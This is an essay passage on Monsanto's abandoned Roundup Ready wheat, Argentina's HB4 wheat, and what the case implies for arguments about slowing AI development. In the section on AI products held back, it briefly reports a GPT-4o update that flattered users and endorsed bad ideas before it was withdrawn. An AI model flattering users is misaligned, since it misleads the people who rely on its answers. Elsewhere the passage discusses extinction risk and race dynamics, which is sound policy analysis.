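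Importers reacted before anyone knew how far the wheat had spread. Japan, the largest buyer of American wheat, and South Korea suspended new purchases of soft white wheat from the Pacific Northwest. Japan, South Korea and the European Union tested wheat they had already imported and found no trace of the gene. Japan and South Korea were buying again by the end of August, about three months after the announcement.

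The effect on prices is harder to establish. A Kansas farmer sued Monsanto within days, alleging that the export limits had lowered wheat prices, and other growers brought class actions. The Congressional Research Service described the trade effects as minimal and did not estimate a fall in price. In November 2014 Monsanto settled with the growers without admitting liability. It put $2.1 million into a fund for farmers in Washington, Oregon and Idaho who had sold soft white wheat between 30 May and 30 November 2013, paid $250,000 to growers' associations and covered legal costs.

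Those three states harvest more than 200 million bushels of wheat in a normal year, so the fund came to roughly a cent a bushel. A settlement is only a rough measure of farmers' losses, because it also reflects each side's chances in court. Still, a cent a bushel is far less than the 26 percent fall in the price of Pacific Northwest white wheat that Wisner had forecast for a commercial launch.

Other crops had done worse when stray GM grain got into the supply. In August 2006, traces of an unapproved GM rice, LibertyLink, turned up in commercial rice from the southern United States. Rice prices fell, and the European Union and Japan refused to buy American rice. Aventis paid more than $120 million to settle lawsuits over the spread of its StarLink maize into food. In Oregon, by contrast, APHIS could tell importers that no GM wheat had reached a grain elevator, and gave them a test so they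 could check for themselves.

### How importers' conduct compares with the surveys

The suspensions support what Asian buyers said in 2002, that they would reject conventional wheat containing even small amounts of GM grain. In 2013 Japan and South Korea stopped ordering a whole region's soft white wheat after APHIS found GM plants in a single field. The Italian miller Costato had similarly threatened to avoid entire regions. The suspensions are better evidence than the survey answers because an importer gives something up by turning away a regular supplier.

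But the buyers came back as soon as they had reason to think the grain was clean, which does not support the idea that one incident would drive them away for good. APHIS validated its DNA test as reliable when one kernel in 200 carried the gene, so a negative result could not exclude smaller traces. Countries with a zero-tolerance policy accepted this limit and resumed buying.

Buyers might have reacted more or less strongly to a commercial crop than they did to the stray plants in Oregon. Japan and South Korea had not approved the wheat, so buyers there who accepted it risked breaking their countries' food laws. If Monsanto had met its conditions, Japan would have approved the wheat before launch, and importers would have had less legal reason to stop buying. But the Oregon problem was brief and had a clear end. If farmers had grown the wheat on millions of acres, mixing would have been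 a permanent risk, and no investigator could have assured customers that the supply was free of it. The Oregon case therefore confirms that buyers cared, but it cannot show how many would have bought elsewhere if GM wheat had become common.

### Later finds in the United States and Canada

More plants turned up over the next six years. In 2014 APHIS began investigating glyphosate-tolerant wheat at a Montana State University research centre in Huntley, where Monsanto had run trials from 2000 to 2003. The Huntley wheat was a different variety from the Oregon wheat, and APHIS ruled out the possibility that either site's wheat had come from the other. Food Safety Magazine (2019) listed further finds in Washington state in 2016, Alberta in 2018 and Washington again in 2019. Tests on the 2019 plants identified two Monsanto lines, MON 71300 and MON 71800, according to the Washington Association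 of Wheat Growers' *APHIS update on GE wheat detection*.

APHIS has required a permit for every planting of GM wheat since the start of 2016. Importers continued to react, though for shorter periods. Japan and South Korea suspended purchases of Canadian wheat after the Alberta find, but both had resumed them by late July 2018. Glen Squires of the Washington Grain Commission predicted in 2016 that customers would keep buying once they had a test for the new variety, according to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *GMO wheat found in Washington field*.

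The finds also support an assumption behind the Saskatchewan economists' case for waiting, that nobody could recall the genes once they had spread. Plants were still appearing, though in tiny numbers, 14 years after the last trials of a wheat that no farmer had bought. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, told NPR that "there's really no way of retracting that gene" after a release.

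### Growers' change of mind and Monsanto's return

Monsanto had complained in 2004 that the wheat industry was not united behind the crop, but five years later much of it was. In May 2009 wheat organisations in the United States, Canada and Australia issued a joint statement in favour of GM wheat and promised to work towards launching it in all three countries at about the same time. Farm groups from the same countries renewed the pledge in 2014. A simultaneous launch would have reduced the danger the Saskatchewan economists saw in going first, because buyers would have had fewer other large exporters to turn to.

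In July 2009 Monsanto bought WestBred, a Montana wheat breeding company, for $45 million. Monsanto had said it might return to wheat around this time, although it now emphasised yield, drought tolerance and disease resistance rather than Roundup Ready wheat. It had brought no GM wheat to market by the time Bayer, the German chemical and seed company, bought it in 2018. Support from growers' organisations was therefore not enough by itself. New traits take a decade or more to develop, and the joint statements committed farm groups, not millers or foreign customers.

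### HB4 wheat

The first GM wheat to go on sale came from Argentina. Bioceres, a company based in Rosario, developed the wheat, called HB4, with a public research team led by the biologist Raquel Chan. HB4 carries a sunflower gene that delays the plant's ageing when water is short, giving it time to recover if rain returns. It also carries a bacterial gene for tolerance to glufosinate, a weedkiller that competes with glyphosate.

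Argentina approved HB4 wheat in October 2020 but would not allow commercial sale until Brazil, its main wheat customer, agreed to import it. Brazil approved flour made from HB4 in November 2021, and Argentina lifted its condition in May 2022. The condition followed from Argentine rules, which Yankelevich explains give a government office 45 days to check whether the main importing countries have approved a new GM crop. If an important importer has not, the office recommends making Argentina's approval conditional on that country's. Canada, by contrast, kept such market questions out of its approvals in 2002.

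Brazil also later approved cultivation. AgWeb's *Brazil Approves GMO Wheat* listed the United States, Colombia, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Nigeria among the countries that allowed HB4 in food and feed, and Indonesia for feed only. The FDA had completed its consultation in June 2022, and the US Department of Agriculture cleared the wheat for cultivation in August 2024. Roundup Ready wheat never reached that last step.

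Bioceres also put the HB4 trait into soybeans, which allows a closer comparison than the one between Monsanto's crops because the company and the drought gene are the same. China, the main buyer of soybeans, did not approve HB4 soybeans until 2022. According to the Argentine farm news site Bichos de Campo, the delay kept them off the market and led Bioceres to concentrate on wheat. The soybeans stalled even though they were for feed and oil, while the wheat went ahead even though it was for bread. This is good evidence that an importing country can determine whether a GM crop goes ahead, whatever the crop's use. But the soybeans were delayed by a government, whereas the customers who worried Monsanto were private firms that might have refused even an approved wheat.

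Brazilian millers had opposed HB4 in 2020, but Brazil kept buying Argentine wheat after the approval. In December 2025 Yankelevich knew of no trade barriers to Argentina's GM crops and put the country's wheat exports for 2024/25 at 14.5 million tons. The widespread boycott that North American growers had feared did not happen. However, HB4 covered only a small part of the wheat area, and Bioceres at first kept the grain separate by closely controlling planting, so Argentina's experience does not show how buyers would respond if GM wheat were common.

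### GM wheat in late 2026

HB4 became the world's first commercial GM wheat about 18 years after Monsanto's decision. Roundup Ready wheat has stayed off the market for more than 22 years, and American and Canadian farmers have yet to grow any GM wheat commercially. In September 2025 Bioceres gave the Colorado Wheat Research Foundation, a growers' organisation, exclusive US rights to HB4. The partners still had to develop and register herbicides for use with it, according to Western Ag Network's *Bioceres Crop Solutions and Colorado Wheat Research Foundation Partner*.

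The area planted with GM wheat in Argentina is uncertain. In the Buenos Aires Times' *GMO wheat developer plunges most in two years amid setbacks*, Bioceres chief executive Federico Trucco spoke of "hundreds of thousands of hectares" out of about six million, with about 20 flour mills buying the grain. Those figures came from the seller, before it withdrew from the seed business. Yankelevich gave the GM share of Argentina's soybeans, maize and cotton, but not of its wheat. The Buenos Aires Times reported that Trucco also acknowledged continuing doubts in the industry and high royalty charges, and said the company had underestimated how much proof ordinary seed customers would want.

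Bioceres Crop Solutions' quarterly seed revenue fell 75 percent, which the company attributed to "the unwinding of the HB4 program" (*Fiscal Fourth Quarter & Full Year 2025 Financial and Operating Results*, 2025). The company stopped producing seed and arranged for two Argentine firms to sell it (El Cronista, *Bioceres abandona la producción de semillas y acuerda con dos empresas argentinas*). A court later declared its parent company bankrupt (GMWatch, *Court declares GM wheat parent company bankrupt*). In January 2026 Bioceres Crop Solutions faced a foreclosure auction of its subsidiary Pro Farm. By October its shares traded at about $0.24, down from a peak of $16 (Bertello, *Millones en juego*, 2026).

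These losses are weak evidence that buyers rejected GM wheat. In the year to June 2025, Bioceres's revenue from fertilisers and other crop nutrition products fell by 37 percent, slightly more than its seed revenue did, because Argentine farmers were short of money and dealers had too much stock. The company had also borrowed heavily. Its seed revenue kept falling in 2026 partly because it had chosen to license the trait instead of selling seed. The company had recovered somewhat by September, when La Nación's *Señales alentadoras* (2026) reported a small operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation.

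HB4 may also have disappointed farmers. Bioceres said that it yielded about 20 percent more than conventional wheat in a drought. Campaigners, in Biodiversidad LA's *Civil society organisations call for the definitive suspension*, cited official data in which it yielded 17 percent less on average in 2021. Farm averages can mislead if farmers plant the drought-tolerant seed on their driest land. *Yield benefit and ecophysiological processes behind the introgression of HaHB4* (2026), a field study in the Argentine Pampas, reported a gain from the sunflower gene, but Chan, who helped invent the trait, contributed to the study. If the critics are right about yields, HB4 could fail even where millers will buy it.

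Bayer, which now owns Monsanto's wheat technology, is investing in hybrid wheat. In July 2026 it signed an exclusive licence with the French seed company RAGT to develop and sell hybrids in Europe and North America, and it projected sales of up to €1 billion a year by the mid-2040s, according to La Nación's *Bayer acelera una apuesta por el trigo híbrido* (2026). Breeders make hybrids by crossing two parent lines, which does not require a foreign gene.

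Other companies are using gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. *Querían lograr un trigo con alto contenido de fibra* (Origlia, 2026) describes a high-fibre wheat that the Chilean firm Neocrop and the Argentine seed company Buck are developing this way. The project has $2.75 million for its final stage. Many governments regulate such plants more lightly than GM crops, so a successful launch would not mean that buyers had accepted the kind of wheat Monsanto shelved.

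## What the case can support in arguments about slowing AI

Some people think that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, writes in *The Coming Wave* that for general-purpose technologies "proliferation is the default". Monsanto had a working product and faced no ban when it stopped, but its decision counts against Suleyman's view only if the company gave up something it had good reason to want.

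### GM crops in the AI literature

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses GM food as a precedent for slowing AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that she guesses have moved far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. "Genetic modification of foods" shares an entry with gene drives and the moratorium that early genetic engineers placed on their own experiments. The list also includes nuclear energy, fracking and human cloning. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than many assume. She repeated the list in a later post, *We can prevent progress*.

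AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is more cautious. It lists three cases that AI Impacts had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It includes "GMOs, in some countries" in a separate list of plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated. Neither list names Monsanto's wheat.

"Some countries" describes Europe better than North America. European governments approved no new GM crops from 1999 to 2002, and European farmers still grow very few. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protests raised the probability of that moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, the protests probably also contributed to the halt in North America by helping to turn European food companies against GM ingredients.

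### Whose restraint it was

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. Monsanto's decision to shelve Roundup Ready wheat can be tested against this definition.

Monsanto fits this definition poorly. Just Food reported that Casale, the executive who explained the halt, called the wheat "less attractive relative to Monsanto's other commercial priorities". The company expected to sell less seed than it had hoped, and customers did not want the grain. Others in the wheat trade come closer to fitting the definition.

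| Actor | What it gave up | What it worried about | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto | Seed fees and some herbicide sales | Its own sales, costs and business relationships | Poor |
| Growers who opposed a launch | Cheaper weed control | Lost buyers, for themselves and for their neighbours | Partial |
| Millers and importers | Perhaps a discount on GM grain | Their own customers' objections | Partial |
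| Consumers who objected | Very little | Their own health, but also the environment and the ethics of genetic modification | Best, though the temptation was small |

The project's stated purpose is broader than its definition. AI Impacts wants to know when large incentives can be overcome by forces arising from ethical concerns, risks to other people or "risks the decisionmaker does not believe in". Monsanto did not believe that its wheat was dangerous, but people who did, or who disliked it for other reasons, made it unprofitable to sell. The wheat is therefore a fair example of outsiders' concerns influencing a company through its market, even though Monsanto showed little restraint.

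The financial incentive to release the wheat was also small. Colin Carter estimated that Canada lost only $200 million a year from the halt. AI Impacts puts the value that some countries gave up by resisting nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the value of geoengineering at a thousand times that.

The wheat fits less well in Grace's list of valuable technologies than with a point she makes before it, that nobody builds machines that are worthless to their makers. She thinks some kinds of advanced AI are worthless in this way, because a system that would probably destroy the world is of no use to the company that builds it. A wheat that nobody would buy was also of little use to Monsanto. The case supports the claim that companies drop products they expect to lose by, but it gives much less support to the claim that they will drop products they expect to profit from.

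### Restraint or ordinary failure

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he points out that technologies nobody built leave few records, while new weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember. When a government drops a project because of its risks, people may later assume the project could never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases. The essay's examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet internet, but no GM crop. In the forum version, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, he added that many cases needed further analysis and that he did not yet think restraint was warranted for AI.

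The opposite mistake is to count an ordinary commercial or technical failure as restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine. But batteries were poor then and remained a handicap for most of the twentieth century. If buyers chose petrol cars for their longer range, the decline of electric cars was not a case of restraint.

Roundup Ready wheat worked as Monsanto intended, so it did not fail for technical reasons. Whether it failed commercially depends on how one classifies the buyers' refusal. Rejecting grain because it bakes badly is an ordinary market choice, but the millers who rejected GM wheat did not object to its quality, and many were responding to their customers' beliefs about safety and nature. If those beliefs count as the kind of concern Grace has in mind, a commercial failure can also be a case of restraint,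 though by customers rather than Monsanto.

A list of halted technologies cannot show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead. Farmers adopted five of the seven GM crops compared earlier, including soybeans and maize, which were worth far more to Monsanto than wheat.

### How the pressures compare

Monsanto's critics had advantages that critics of AI companies mostly lack. Maas names three features that seem to have helped restraint in past cases: a long development path with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. All three were present in the wheat case. Monsanto had worked on the wheat for seven years without selling any, it owned the trait, and many consumers disliked GM food. Maas considers these features weak or absent in AI.

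A few dozen milling companies and importers bought much of the exported wheat, and they could get the same thing from another country. AI companies sell to a much larger and more varied set of customers, some of whom would find it hard to leave. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* argued in 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was so embedded in the systems of the US government and its suppliers that the Trump administration would have to drop its contract dispute with the company.

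AI is also easy to sell to one customer and not to another. The growers' fears depended on how hard it was to keep two kinds of grain apart, a problem software does not have. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in 2023 and in the European Union only in 2025, and European doubts did not stop Americans from using it in the meantime.

Growers who never planted GM wheat could still have lost money from it, and people who never use AI could still lose work to it or suffer in a catastrophe. But the growers belonged to organisations whose cooperation Monsanto needed, and most people who may be harmed by AI have no such leverage over its developers. Artists have a little, because developers have trained models on their work. Harrison suggested that protesters ally with artists because their copyright lawsuits might make training harder.

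No competitor was waiting to sell herbicide-tolerant GM wheat if Monsanto stopped, and any company that tried would have met the same resistance from buyers. Monsanto said it would watch other firms' progress on traits such as disease resistance. AI has several leading developers, so one company's withdrawal achieves less. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay on slowing AI that a company that drops out of the race can spend more on safety research, but the remaining companies continue to create the risk.

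Something close to this happened in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and does not conclude that a race between them is inevitable. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds the system first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. If you expect it to wait, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, so you may well prefer to wait.

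Wheat growers had a worse problem than the two countries in Carlsmith's example, because each grower would have gained by planting the seed whatever the others did. The growers needed someone to stop the sale altogether, while each country mainly needs good reason to believe that the other will wait. But the example assumes that both governments take the danger seriously, and a government that did not would rush regardless.

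The wheat offered farmers cheaper weed control but offered almost nothing to the people who would eat it, whereas people who use AI benefit from it themselves. A reader who commented on Grace's *We can prevent progress* thought this difference made her precedents weak. He argued that stopping superintelligence would have massive economic costs, require fast global coordination, and have to happen before there was a scientific consensus or a concrete disaster. He wrote that none of her examples combined all three difficulties, and that the genetic ones did not have comparable economic costs. Another reader replied that giving up a future gain is easier than damaging the existing economy, and that nobody was proposing to take away today's chatbots. The wheat case fits that reply, because Monsanto stopped before any farmer depended on the wheat.

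No government thought it needed herbicide-tolerant wheat to keep up with an enemy. Many officials in the United States and China think this about AI, so nuclear weapons programmes are a more useful precedent here than wheat. Maas notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Sweden was able to build a bomb by the late 1950s and formally gave up the effort in 1968. Harrison thinks public opposition played some part in this, along with the cost and doubts about the bomb's value as a deterrent.

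AI has one weak point that the wheat lacked. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI hardware supply chain. Governments could therefore limit AI by regulating a small number of firms, which is a very different mechanism from the one that stopped the wheat.

### Could customers stop an AI company?

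Harrison studied the European protests against GM crops for lessons about AI, and he doubted that campaigns aimed at companies would halt its development. He argued that AI developers were not working for short-term profit, noting that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. He also thought a boycott was impractical because people used AI for so many purposes, and that many models were free, so unhappy users could not protest by refusing to buy them.

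The first reason has probably weakened since 2023. AI companies now sell to large businesses and government agencies, so they could lose significant revenue if a campaign persuaded those customers to leave.

Monsanto's decision does not show that a customer campaign could stop AI development. Wheat was a small project for Monsanto, which had maize, cotton and soybeans to fall back on. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business. Their investors have paid for the prospect of more capable models, and a company that stopped making them would lose most of its value. Customers are more likely to change how these companies behave than to make them give up their main product.

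Campaigners have tried to put pressure on AI companies. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) recorded growing attention to QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using ChatGPT, and what it called the biggest anti-AI protest yet, in London. Employees once looked like a stronger source of pressure. Harrison cites Google's 2018 decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, after about 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. But Abdalla's *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* finds that such successes have become rarer. Companies now retaliate more often, and some sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from workers.

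### AI products that companies have held back

AI companies sometimes withhold or withdraw products, though seldom for Monsanto's reason. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Customer pressure and its own view of safety both gave OpenAI reason to withdraw the update, and it gave up little by going back to the previous version. Customer pressure had the opposite effect that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying customers.

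Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. Families had sued the company over harm to their children. Monsanto also had reason to fear lawsuits if its wheat caused other farmers to lose sales.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clearer case than Monsanto's wheat of a company acting on its own judgement about safety. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to fix their systems. Plenty of customers would have paid for it, so the decision is a better example of a company resisting temptation, although Anthropic also had its reputation to protect and kept the model for its own use.

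Monsanto's decision not to sell Roundup Ready wheat removed nearly all of the risk to growers' markets, and the company would have earned nothing from wheat it never sold. But a decision not to release an AI model may leave much of the danger in place, because the company can still use the model to write code and do research, including research on the next model.

The two companies also set different conditions for going ahead or stopping. Monsanto promised not to launch until it had willing buyers. The Anthropic Institute, in a passage quoted by the writer Robin Sloan, says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It wants systems for developers to verify that others had slowed down. Anthropic is concerned mainly with its rivals, whom Monsanto could largely ignore.

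### GM crops as a warning against caution

Other writers draw the opposite lesson from GM crops. In *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, Andrew Grotto of Stanford University describes a technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe and that promises to reduce poverty and improve lives, while some commentators warn of a planet-wide catastrophe. He words the description to fit either GM organisms or AI. On this reading, the danger is that public distrust will deprive people of a useful technology.

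Greg Daws, president of the North Dakota Grain Growers Association, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Biotech Firm Scraps Research on Designer Wheat*, that foreign buyers would "without a doubt" have eventually accepted the wheat. He already grew Roundup Ready soybeans and canola, and said they let him plough less, lose less soil, burn less fuel and use a third less herbicide. If he was right about the buyers, growers gave up these benefits unnecessarily.

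Daws and Grace could both be right, because Grace asks whether people can hold back a technology and Daws asks whether they should have. A successful campaign against a harmless product is still evidence that campaigns can succeed, but it is also a reason to worry about how they will be used. People who cite GM food to show that AI can be slowed are relying on a case in which many scientists think the public was mistaken.

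The two technologies also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. The Saskatchewan economists who advised waiting on GM wheat reasoned that a government could license it later but could never recall it once licensed. Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to AI. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of a well-run pause would easily achieve that, but is less sure about later decades.
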